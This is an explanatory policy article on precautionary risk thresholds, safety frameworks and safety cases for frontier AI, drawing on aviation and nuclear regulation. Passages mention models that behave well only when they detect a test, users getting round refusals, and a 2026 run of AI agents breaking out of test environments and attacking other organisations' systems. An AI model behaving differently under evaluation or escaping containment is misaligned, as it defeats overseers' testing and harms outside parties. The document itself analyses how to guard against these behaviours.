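# Precautionary risk thresholds for AI before deployment: who sets them and how they relate to safety frameworks

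## Risk thresholds, safety frameworks and the precautionary principle

A precautionary requirement for artificial intelligence would require a developer to show, before releasing a model, that the remaining risk of serious harm was below a limit fixed in advance. Governments already license new medicines in roughly this way. The AI proposals mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. They are meant to settle who decides how much risk a release may impose on people who did not agree to it. For example, a person who falls ill because a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a pathogen has not accepted even the terms that the chatbot's customers accept, and may live in a country where the company has no office.

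Developers mostly decide how much risk is acceptable, often implicitly. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, observe that a company that releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk. It might, for example, accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. They think regulators have a stronger claim to set that figure, because the harm falls on outsiders and companies have weaker incentives to take it into account. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues more bluntly that developers choose which risks to look at, set the thresholds and then judge their own safeguards sufficient, so a question for society is answered by "the party whose conduct is in question".

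Governments have begun to seek a role in overseeing frontier AI. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as the journalist Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). A diplomatic statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), followed in November. Its signatories hold that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Mandatory testing would still require a threshold to determine which test results should stop a release.

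### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people amounts to one expected death a year, the same as an accident that kills exactly one person every year. Yet few people would find the two equally acceptable, and some regulators deliberately hold large accidents to a stricter standard. Limits on deaths tend to be set as several pairs of numbers, for example with one maximum likelihood for accidents that kill ten people and a lower one for accidents that kill a thousand. Risk in this sense includes only harm. Decision-makers weigh a technology's benefits later, when they choose how much risk to accept in return.

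A threshold is the point at which a developer must do more than it already does. AI policy uses three kinds of threshold, each requiring a different measurement.

The crudest measure is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a source of "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can count compute easily and forecast it early in development, but it is a very rough guide to danger because a heavily trained model may be harmless. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use a compute threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and never to decide whether a model may be released.

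Capability thresholds track the danger more closely. A company might, for instance, require stronger safeguards before releasing a model that can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Testers can check for that ability with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. But evaluations don't measure how many people want such a weapon, how competent those people are, whether they can get access to the model, or how well society has prepared. Two models with identical abilities can therefore carry quite different risks. One company may serve its model through filters and cut off anyone who abuses it, while another publishes its model's weights (the trained parameters) and can never recall them. Koessler and colleagues still consider capability thresholds the best available trigger for extra safety measures, including fast ones such as a pause.

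A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues give a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The limit applies to marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to an existing danger. They leave X and Y blank, and most of the political difficulty is in choosing those values. They consider this the ideal kind of threshold because it concerns what people care about, but an immature one because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They advise companies to write down a risk threshold first, work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and then use those capabilities as the everyday triggers.

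On this view, every capability threshold implies a judgement about acceptable risk, even if nobody has stated it. In 2024 the companies mostly had not stated theirs. Koessler and colleagues found that they asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm but gave much less attention to how likely that was. The terminology is also confusing. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what were really levels of capability, and the US standards agency NIST uses "risk tolerances" for limits on risk.

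### Weak and strong precaution

Much of the argument over the precautionary principle is about who has to show whether a model exceeds a risk threshold, and what follows when nobody can tell. A threshold alone does not settle either question. The principle developed in environmental and health policy, partly out of regret over dangers that were addressed too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. For years, people treated the lack of scientific proof of a link with lung disease as a reason to disregard the danger. By the time researchers established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

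The same article distinguishes three states of knowledge. Decision theorists use "risk" more narrowly than Koessler and colleagues do, to mean cases where a person knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Under "uncertainty" she knows the outcomes but has no usable probabilities, and under "ignorance" she cannot list the outcomes. Much of the worry about AI concerns uncertainty or ignorance. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé point out in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026) that we may know advanced systems can help with certain cyber tasks and still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become. Policymakers then have to act on thin evidence or wait for conclusive data that may arrive too late.

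The standard text for the weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Principle 15 assigns no burden of proof, so in practice the burden stays with whoever wants the protection. Applied to an AI release, it would let a government demand filters or further testing in response to a credible warning, without first proving that the model would help anyone build a weapon. But the government would have to take the initiative and defend the cost, and the developer could release the model if the government did nothing.

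The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) brought together about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, the Wisconsin headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* records their agreement that when an activity raises threats of harm, precautionary measures should follow even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent "should bear the burden of proof". The participants also wanted an open and democratic process that included the people who might be affected and considered "no action" as an option. Including those people matters about as much as the burden of proof for a technology whose risks fall largely on non-customers.

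The version of the precautionary principle that carries over most easily to AI is probably the one that the legal scholar Sachs defends in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). Under this version, if a product poses serious threats to health or the environment, the law presumes that regulation should apply, even though nobody fully understands the threat, and the firm that wants to sell the product has to overcome that presumption. American drug law already works like this, since a manufacturer must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can market a new medicine. When Sachs wrote, American chemicals law worked the other way round. The Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and the vast majority of chemicals in products such as cookware and toys had no basic toxicity data. A chemical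 firm that did no research therefore faced little risk of restriction, whereas a drug firm has to do research before it can sell a new medicine.

A developer's tests may not settle whether its new model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Without a precautionary rule, the developer can release the model despite this uncertainty. Under the weak principle, a regulator may intervene but need not. Under the strong principle, the developer must run better tests, add safeguards or withhold the model. Legislation tends to mix these approaches. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) interprets the Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality, so that low-risk uses avoid undue burdens.

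Strong precaution may be hard to reconcile with numerical thresholds. The Wingspread participants blamed past failures particularly on decisions "based on risk assessment", which any risk threshold requires. A threshold above zero would also make no sense if developers had to prove that their models posed no danger at all. Sachs argues that strong precaution does not require eliminating all risk. It requires those who create a risk to research and justify it, and he would even allow a cost-benefit test if the firm had to prove that the benefits were larger. If he is right, a precautionary threshold for AI combines two choices that a legislature could also make separately: how much risk may remain, and who bears the consequences when there is too little evidence to tell whether the risk is within that limit.

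### What a safety framework is, and how a precautionary requirement differs

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for, which thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches one. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the usual steps: assessing the risks, setting thresholds beforehand, committing to particular safeguards at each threshold, checking the residual risk (what remains with the safeguards in place) and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready. These steps were voluntary, and the government thought companies were "best placed" to judge which practices applied to them. Frameworks have since become part of European regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers write "Safety and Security Frameworks", which must also describe who inside the company is responsible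 for risk, according to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department.

Most frameworks amount to a promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will apply certain safeguards. A precautionary requirement would instead limit the risk that may remain after safeguards, and would allow release only with proof that the model stays within that limit.

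In the virus example, a developer with a safety framework finds that its model has crossed the biology threshold, turns on the filters and monitoring it promised for that level, and releases the model. It has kept its commitment, whether or not the filters reduce the risk to a level that the people exposed to it would accept. Under a precautionary requirement, the developer would also have to show how often the filters fail, what a determined user could do when they fail, and that the resulting risk is below the limit.

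Risk thresholds and safety frameworks overlap. Frameworks do consider residual risk, as *The Conscience Fallacy* concedes. A developer can also include a risk threshold in its own framework, and a government can set a capability threshold by law. The more persistent disagreement is over who judges. When a company writes its own framework, it sets the threshold and interprets the tests for a model it wants to release. In November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisors and its ethics group called for more independent judgment. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they described safety and security as "absolute prerequisites" for AI development and deployment. They wanted stronger testing for deployments that are high-risk or hard to reverse, and the capacity for Europe to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it. The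 word "prerequisites" suggests strong precaution, but someone still has to decide what level of safety is sufficient.

Advocates of government thresholds want a public authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, and want developers to prove before release that their models comply. Defenders of developers' own frameworks argue that the companies know their models best and should set the thresholds themselves, revising them as the science improves. Some legislators have compromised by requiring developers to have a framework but letting them choose the threshold. Koessler and colleagues would like regulators to set risk thresholds eventually, but would use those thresholds only to inform decisions until risk estimates become more reliable. Opponents of a precautionary requirement object that holding a technology back also creates risks, which is why Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary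 Principle* (2003), concluded that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all".

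## How a precautionary requirement would work, from threshold to release decision

Proposals for AI mostly borrow their procedure from aviation and nuclear regulators, who have compared risk estimates with fixed limits for decades. Somebody decides which harms count and sets a limit for them. The developer works out how its model could lead to those harms, estimates the risk, adds safeguards and estimates the residual risk. If that is below the limit, with some margin for error, the developer may release the model. It repeats the process when anything important changes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds much the same sequence in general risk-management standards. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) finds that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk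 and companies have to demonstrate that they stay within it.

### Choosing the harms and fixing the limit

Nobody could test a model against a limit on "AI risk" in general. Koessler and colleagues suggest sorting risks by the kind of harm, such as deaths or economic damage, and perhaps also by its cause, so that deaths from biological attacks might have their own limit. The regulator would also need a rule for which harms to attribute to the model. It could ask whether the harm would have happened without the model, but a general-purpose model contributes a little to a great many events. One possible rule would count harm to users and harm done by criminals who use the model, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

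Misuse makes the scope harder to settle. Ziosi and colleagues think developers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, but report that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Listing them is difficult because a model's abilities depend partly on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

A narrower category of harm should have a stricter limit, because it makes up a smaller part of the total risk. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is almost the same total. An AI regulator would also have to consider the number of models. If ten companies each release a model that just meets the limit, the public bears roughly ten times the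 risk the limit seems to allow.

A risk limit also has to specify a period and an area. The aviation industry measures risk per flight-hour, and the nuclear industry measures it per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies, though a biological weapon can take several years to develop, in which case the harm would fall outside the period. American nuclear rules cover individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. A chatbot's users and their victims can be anywhere, so an AI limit may have to cover the whole world.

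For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, the limit would normally apply to marginal risk, the risk the model adds. This would be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the baseline is difficult. A company could compare its model with a world without AI or with one where competitors' models are already on sale, and the second comparison will usually show a much smaller increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies may also include the models they expect competitors to release, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

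*Affirmative safety* (2024), which proposes that developers should have to prove their risks acceptable, gives illustrative limits, including 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of human control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It doesn't specify a period for these figures, which is a serious gap because 1 in 100,000 per day allows about 365 times as much risk as 1 in 100,000 per year. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose eventually stating the limit as probability multiplied by severity. Until severity is easier to quantify, they would accept a yearly probability for an event described in words, such as a 10% chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

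A regulator can also limit the probability of an event that comes before the harm. In the United States, according to Behrens and Özcan, nuclear operators must show that the risk of damage to the reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. Core damage may hurt nobody outside the plant, but engineers can estimate its probability more easily than they can estimate deaths. The equivalent event for AI might be a terrorist obtaining a working pathogen, whether or not he releases it.

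### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known precedent comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft. Under this guidance, a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. Campos and colleagues convert this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The limits for milder failures are higher, at about 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a small number of people, and about 1 in 100,000 for a "major" one, which might injure some people.

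The figure of one in a billion goes back to some rough arithmetic in the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted system faults to cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

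10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The calculation started from the accident rate at the time and used no theory of how much risk passengers should accept. The result applies to each type of failure separately, but it is easy to misread as a target for accidents overall.

The FAA doesn't let manufacturers rely on the figure alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, and a design that meets the figure on paper still falls short if experience shows that such a failure can happen. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers may use a disciplined development process to keep errors out, which must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more damage. For some evacuation equipment, such as emergency lighting, the agency could not find scenarios with calculable probabilities, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests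 instead. These qualifications probably matter more for AI than the figure does, because a language model is much closer to a system too complex to test exhaustively than to a valve with a known failure rate.

### Britain's two nuclear thresholds

British nuclear regulation uses two risk thresholds. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper threshold is 1 in 1,000. Between the two thresholds, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues explain that a risk normally counts as ALARP once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator whose plant posed a risk of 1 in 100,000 would therefore have to install a cheap backup pump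 that substantially reduced the risk, but would not have to rebuild the plant to reduce it slightly.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, describes these thresholds as an aid to inspectors' judgement with no legal status. The legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An old plant above the upper threshold can keep running if its operator shows that no practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to bring the risk down. Below the lower threshold, inspectors should stop asking for improvements. The figures may also change. ONR (2026) planned to publish the final principles by the end of the year, and to update its risk framework once a government panel of experts had reported on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

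Critics of ALARP call it vague and think it makes operators too cautious, while its defenders value the steady pressure to reduce risk. Its main attraction for AI would be that developers could not treat the threshold as a target, because a company just under it would still have to add any cheap safeguard it had left out.

A limit on the risk to each individual can miss very large accidents. Suppose a model added a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that killed 8 million people, about a thousandth of the world's population. Each person's added risk of death would be one in a million a year, the level ONR considers broadly acceptable. But ONR also has a separate upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people, and the model's risk would be 100 times higher.

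Regulators often draw limits for large accidents on an F/N diagram, which has the number of deaths (N) on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people (F) on the vertical axis. The limit is a line that slopes down to the right, because deadlier accidents have to be rarer. An activity passes if its curve stays under the line everywhere. ONR sets levels for only one number of deaths, 100, where its lower level is 1 in 10 million a year.

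### Turning the threshold into something testable

Because no test measures the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, a developer needs a risk model to estimate it. The model divides the route to harm into steps that experts can estimate separately. Campos and colleagues point to event trees and fault trees, diagrams that nuclear and aviation engineers use for this purpose. An event tree follows an initial fault forward to its consequences, and a fault tree works back from a failure to its possible causes. For a biological attack, the steps might run from having the idea, through acquiring and growing the pathogen, to releasing it. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, so that no one person can easily bias the overall estimate towards a convenient answer.

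The developer can use the risk threshold directly by estimating the risk of a release and comparing it with the threshold. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates it again. Most other industries use risk thresholds this way. The developer can also use the threshold indirectly, by working back through the risk model to set its capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use their safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements.

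Indirect use probably suits AI better for now, partly because a company doesn't have to redo the whole risk estimate for every release. But a capability threshold can be wrong or go out of date, and a direct risk estimate may reveal this. Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds both directly and indirectly.

Campos and colleagues include safeguards in the same calculation. They pair a "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, with a "key control indicator", such as how often people get round the model's refusals. Each pair forms a rule that if a model reaches a certain score, its safeguards must reach a certain strength. In their fictional example, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must keep its security at a specified level so that the chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year.

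Test scores have to be linked to real-world risk. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts, over several rounds, which tasks an AI model would have to perform before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. Those tasks then become the test. Once the developer knows the limit and the AI model's score, it can use the risk model to work out how strong the safeguards must be. If the safeguards are already as strong as the developer can make them, it can instead use the risk model to work out the highest capability it can safely allow. Campos and colleagues think developers will more often be in this second position, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks. They also concede that linking scores to real-world risk remains difficult, and one of the main disputes about risk thresholds is whether anyone can do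 it well enough.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty biological attack. The developer's experts expect five serious attempts a year by people who turn to the model, and judge that its help makes each attempt 0.2 percentage points likelier to succeed. All these numbers are invented. Without safeguards, the added risk per year is

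5 × 0.002 = 0.01

or 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the limit. (Strictly, this is the expected number of additional attacks, but at values this small it is almost the same as the probability of one.)

The developer then adds safeguards. If an attacker whom the safeguards block is no better off than he would have been without the model, the residual risk is 0.01 multiplied by the share of attempts that get through.

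| Share of attempts blocked | Added risk per year | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Same limit with a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | Fails | Fails |
| 95% | 5 in 10,000 | Fails | Fails |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | Just meets it | Fails |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | Meets it | Just meets it |

Blocking 95% of attackers sounds impressive and still leaves the risk at five times the limit.

The percentages here refer to whole attempts, each of which may involve months of work by a determined person, rather than single messages. If a filter catches 95% of dangerous messages, and an attacker sends 20 different ones that each have an independent 5% chance of slipping past, at least one gets through about 64% of the time. A developer that used its per-message figure in the calculation would badly overstate how effective its safeguards are.

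The same numbers give capability thresholds. With no safeguards, the model stays within the limit only if it adds no more than 0.002 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success (0.0001 ÷ 5 = 0.00002). With safeguards that block 99% of attempts, it can add up to 0.2 percentage points. Experts would then have to say which score on a biology test corresponds to each of these increases. The test score would be the risk indicator, and the 99% block rate would be the control indicator.

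### Allowing for uncertainty

At 99%, a sixth attempt each year would push the risk over the limit, so the developer needs a margin. Making that margin a factor of ten is as arbitrary as the other numbers in the example.

Regulators differ on where to add a margin for uncertainty. The FAA wants manufacturers to allow for imprecise failure data in the estimate itself. If a manufacturer cannot validate data or assumptions that determine whether a failure is acceptable, it should make the analysis or the design more cautious, or show that the conclusion holds anyway. ONR prefers operators to compare a realistic best estimate with its risk levels, because those levels came from industrial experience. It expects them to offset uncertainty with a cautious design and cautious assumptions behind the safety argument.

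An AI rule would have to specify one approach, or two developers could report figures that are not comparable. Margins also multiply when a developer combines several cautious estimates. If it doubled its estimates of the number of attackers, the help each one gets and the share who get past the safeguards, it would already have an eightfold margin, and a further factor of ten would make the margin eightyfold. ONR therefore advises operators to check whether several cautious assumptions together create more caution than the case needs.

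### The safety case and the decision

The developer would set all this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the nuclear industry, a safety case typically has a header document that states the overall claims and supporting documents that give the arguments and evidence for each. In the invented example, the main claim would be that releasing the model adds less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack per year. It would depend on narrower claims: that people make no more than five serious attempts a year, that the model adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, that the safeguards block 99.9% of attempts, and that nobody steals the weights. The claim about theft is easy to forget, but the safeguards would block none of a thief's attempts, because he could run the model without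 its filters.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Intelligence assessments might support a claim about the number of attempts, and trials with novices might support one about how much a model helps. *Affirmative safety* divides the technical evidence into three groups: a model's outputs, its internal workings and how its developer trained it. Outputs can mislead if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. One suggested check uses pairs of models that give identical answers, though one has learned to follow instructions and the other to follow them only while somebody is watching. If a developer's tools for examining internal workings cannot tell the two apart, their results are weak evidence that a new model is safe. As of 2024, research on models' internal workings had produced nothing that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. *Affirmative safety* also counts evidence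 about the company, such as its information security and its ability to respond to an emergency.

A safety case includes instructions as well as arguments. ONR expects operators to set out the plant's safe operating limits, the testing and maintenance that the argument assumes, the training staff need and the emergency plans. An AI developer might have to state that its case holds only while it serves the model through its own filters, so it could not later publish the weights under the same case. ONR also wants operators to acknowledge weaknesses and optimistic assumptions, and to write the case so that independent reviewers can check it. Managers with direct responsibility for safety must own the case. A good safety case does not make a plant safe unless staff carry out what it requires.

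A developer can argue that a weak model is safe because it would be of little help to an attacker. Once tests show that a model could do serious damage, the developer has to show instead that its safeguards work and that the model will not cause harm by itself. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that could give high assurance of this for large language models.

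Whoever makes the release decision then compares the residual risk, including the margin, with the threshold. Under a strict rule, the developer may not release a model above the threshold until it has reduced the risk. Because the developer carries the burden of proof, it also may not release a model whose safety case is inconclusive. Campos and colleagues would also pause development if the developer could not make its safeguards as strong as required. Koessler and colleagues prefer milder consequences while risk estimates remain poor. A company that exceeded the threshold might have to run further evaluations with outside testers, or inform its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto.

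Two thresholds in the British style would allow an intermediate result. Suppose the regulator in the example added a lower threshold of 1 in 1,000,000. A developer that blocked 99.9% of attempts would have a residual risk of 1 in 100,000, which is inside the ALARP band. It could release the model after showing that the cost of any further safeguard was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To get below the band, it would have to block 99.99%.

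Most of this work can be done before a model is ready for release. Campos and colleagues want developers to set the limit, build the risk models and prepare the safeguards before the final training run, when they can already predict roughly how capable the model will be. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and a team that starts late will be under commercial pressure to cut corners before the release date. During training and before release, the developer would mainly measure the indicators and search for dangers that nobody had predicted.

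### Reassessing after release

When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, the FAA expects it to assess at least how the change affects the existing safety assessment. Nuclear plants also age, so ONR wants operators to update their safety cases after modifications, incidents or new research, and to review them comprehensively at regular intervals.

A released AI model can become more dangerous even if its weights never change. Users connect it to new tools, somebody publishes a way round its refusals, or more criminals start to use it. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to keep measuring both the risk and the control indicators after release, and to watch for outside signs such as a rise in AI-assisted cybercrime.

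In the invented example, suppose a year after release the number of attempts has doubled to ten, and a new trick has cut the share that the safeguards block from 99.9% to 98%. The added risk is now 10 × 0.002 × 0.02, or 4 in 10,000. It was a tenth of the limit at release and is now four times the limit. If the developer serves the model itself, it can repair the filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall them, so its original safety case would have had to allow for changes like these.

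Reassessment can also relax a requirement. The FAA lets a manufacturer that built in extra caution for a novel system use data collected in service to, for example, lengthen the interval between checks. An AI developer that had assumed five serious attempts a year but detected only one might ask for similar relief. The regulator would have to be careful about granting it, because a low count may only mean that the developer's monitoring misses the more skilful attackers.

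## The case for thresholds set by government, with proof owed by the developer

A developer could follow the whole procedure, from risk model to safety case, with a limit it chose itself. People who want governments to set the limit object that most of the harm would fall on outsiders, that a company profits from releasing its model, and that nobody has authorised the company's board to accept risks on the public's behalf. They usually add that the developer should have to prove before release that its model is within the limit, because a public limit achieves little if officials must first prove that a model they have barely seen exceeds it.

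### Why developers should not choose the limit

Some invented figures show the problem with a company's incentives. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to make $2 billion by releasing a model, and the release carries a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic that costs the world $5 trillion. The expected damage is

0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

which is more than twice the profit. But a court can't take more from the company than it owns, so the company's own expected loss is at most

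0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

and the release looks like a gain of at least $1.5 billion. Economists call a company in this position "judgment-proof". In practice it might pay far less, because the victims would have to trace the pathogen back to a chatbot. The argument is weaker for smaller harms. If the worst a model could do was $10 billion of damage, the company could pay for all of it, and the threat of lawsuits might make it careful enough. So the incentive argument for a limit fixed in advance applies mainly to disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

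A company that holds back a risky model may lose customers to a rival that releases one, while the public still faces much the same danger. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a policy proposal from a company that builds and sells AI, describes companies and countries as racing "without rules". If a government held every developer in its country to the same limit, each could be cautious without falling behind its domestic rivals.

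A company can also talk itself into accepting more risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that any risk threshold helps protect against such motivated reasoning, because a manager who has already written down a number cannot easily decide, after a bad test result, that a little more risk is fine. A threshold set by a regulator adds protection because the company cannot rewrite it a week before launch, as it could its own. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. A government threshold may strengthen that temptation, since the estimate would be the only number the company still controlled. Someone outside the company therefore has to check the estimate, and most of the proposals of late 2026 provide for this.

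The argument that governments have more legitimacy to set thresholds would hold even if companies were scrupulous. Whoever sets an acceptable level of risk has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. A company's engineers may know better than anyone how likely their model is to help a terrorist, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide that strangers should bear the risk in exchange for, say, faster drug discovery. Koessler and colleagues therefore call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to experiment with their own in the meantime.

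Consent can make a risk acceptable, as it does for a patient in a drug trial, but nobody could get consent from everyone a pandemic might reach. A decision by an accountable government is probably the nearest workable substitute. Officials can consult the people affected, as American nuclear regulators did when they set their safety goals. They can also decide questions of fairness that engineering data can't settle, such as whether children and prisoners deserve extra protection. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons.

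Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026). They hold that researchers and industry should advise, but that decisions about which risks society should accept, and which safeguards it needs, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

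One weakness of the legitimacy argument is that governments answer only to their own voters. The committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models. If the US government set a threshold, it would be accepting risk for people in Britain, who have no vote there. Governments also have interests of their own. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. A government that wants a capable model for its army may not judge the model's safety neutrally. These points weaken the case for leaving thresholds to any one government, but they do less to support leaving them to companies, because the public cannot vote out a company's board or easily take it to court over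 a risk that has not yet caused harm.

### Affirmative safety and the burden of proof

In *Affirmative safety*, the 2024 paper whose illustrative limits for biological weapons and loss of control appeared above, Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set thresholds for the gravest risks. Anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk system would have to present a positive case that their activities stay below those thresholds. Under this requirement, which they call affirmative safety, a developer cannot pass merely because nobody has found a problem. If its testers spent two weeks trying to get a model to help with a pathogen and failed, the developer would still have to show why that failure is good evidence that a terrorist with a year to spend would also fail.

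The requirement covers development as well as release, because someone could steal or lose control of a dangerous model before any customer used it. It is much stricter than NIST's voluntary risk-management framework, which advises organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate but does not set a limit.

One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. A company has the model, the training records, the logs of how people use it and the staff who built it, while a regulator starts with almost none of these. If the regulator had to prove danger, the company would gain by not looking for danger, as chemical firms did under the American law that Sachs criticised.

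The other reason is that the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that holding a model back for six months costs society $3 billion in lost benefits if the model was in fact safe, and that releasing it costs $300 billion if it was dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. Holding the model back is the better choice when

*p* × 300 > (1 − *p*) × 3

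which is true whenever *p* is above about 1%. The regulator should therefore be about 99% sure that the model is safe before letting it out, and asking the developer to supply that assurance seems fair. For a translation tool that could do at most $3 billion of damage, the break-even point is 50%, and there is no reason to tilt the rules against release. This is probably the best explanation of why most advocates would put the burden only on developers of the most capable models.

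The result depends heavily on how long the proof takes. If the developer needed ten years to produce it and the lost benefits came to $60 billion, the break-even probability would rise to about 17%. A requirement that developers can meet with a few months of extra work is much easier to defend than one that nobody knows how to meet.

### Who would set the standard under the proposals of late 2026

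In the second half of 2026, politicians on both sides of the Atlantic began to propose fairly detailed public standards. The immediate cause was a run of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry in October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to current representatives of four large developers (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

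California published its recommendations on the same day as the British report. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned them from a state agency advised by four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the full document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that U.S. senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a "duty of care" on AI companies. The American framework that mentions the Pentagon's spending is unsigned and lists no sponsor, so its origin is harder to determine.

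None of these was law in early December 2026. The table gives what each would do.

| Proposal | Who would set the standard | What evidence the developer would owe | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK report, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | The government, accountable to Parliament | Evidence of safety before release, with independent verification | The government, under a new power to restrict or halt deployment |
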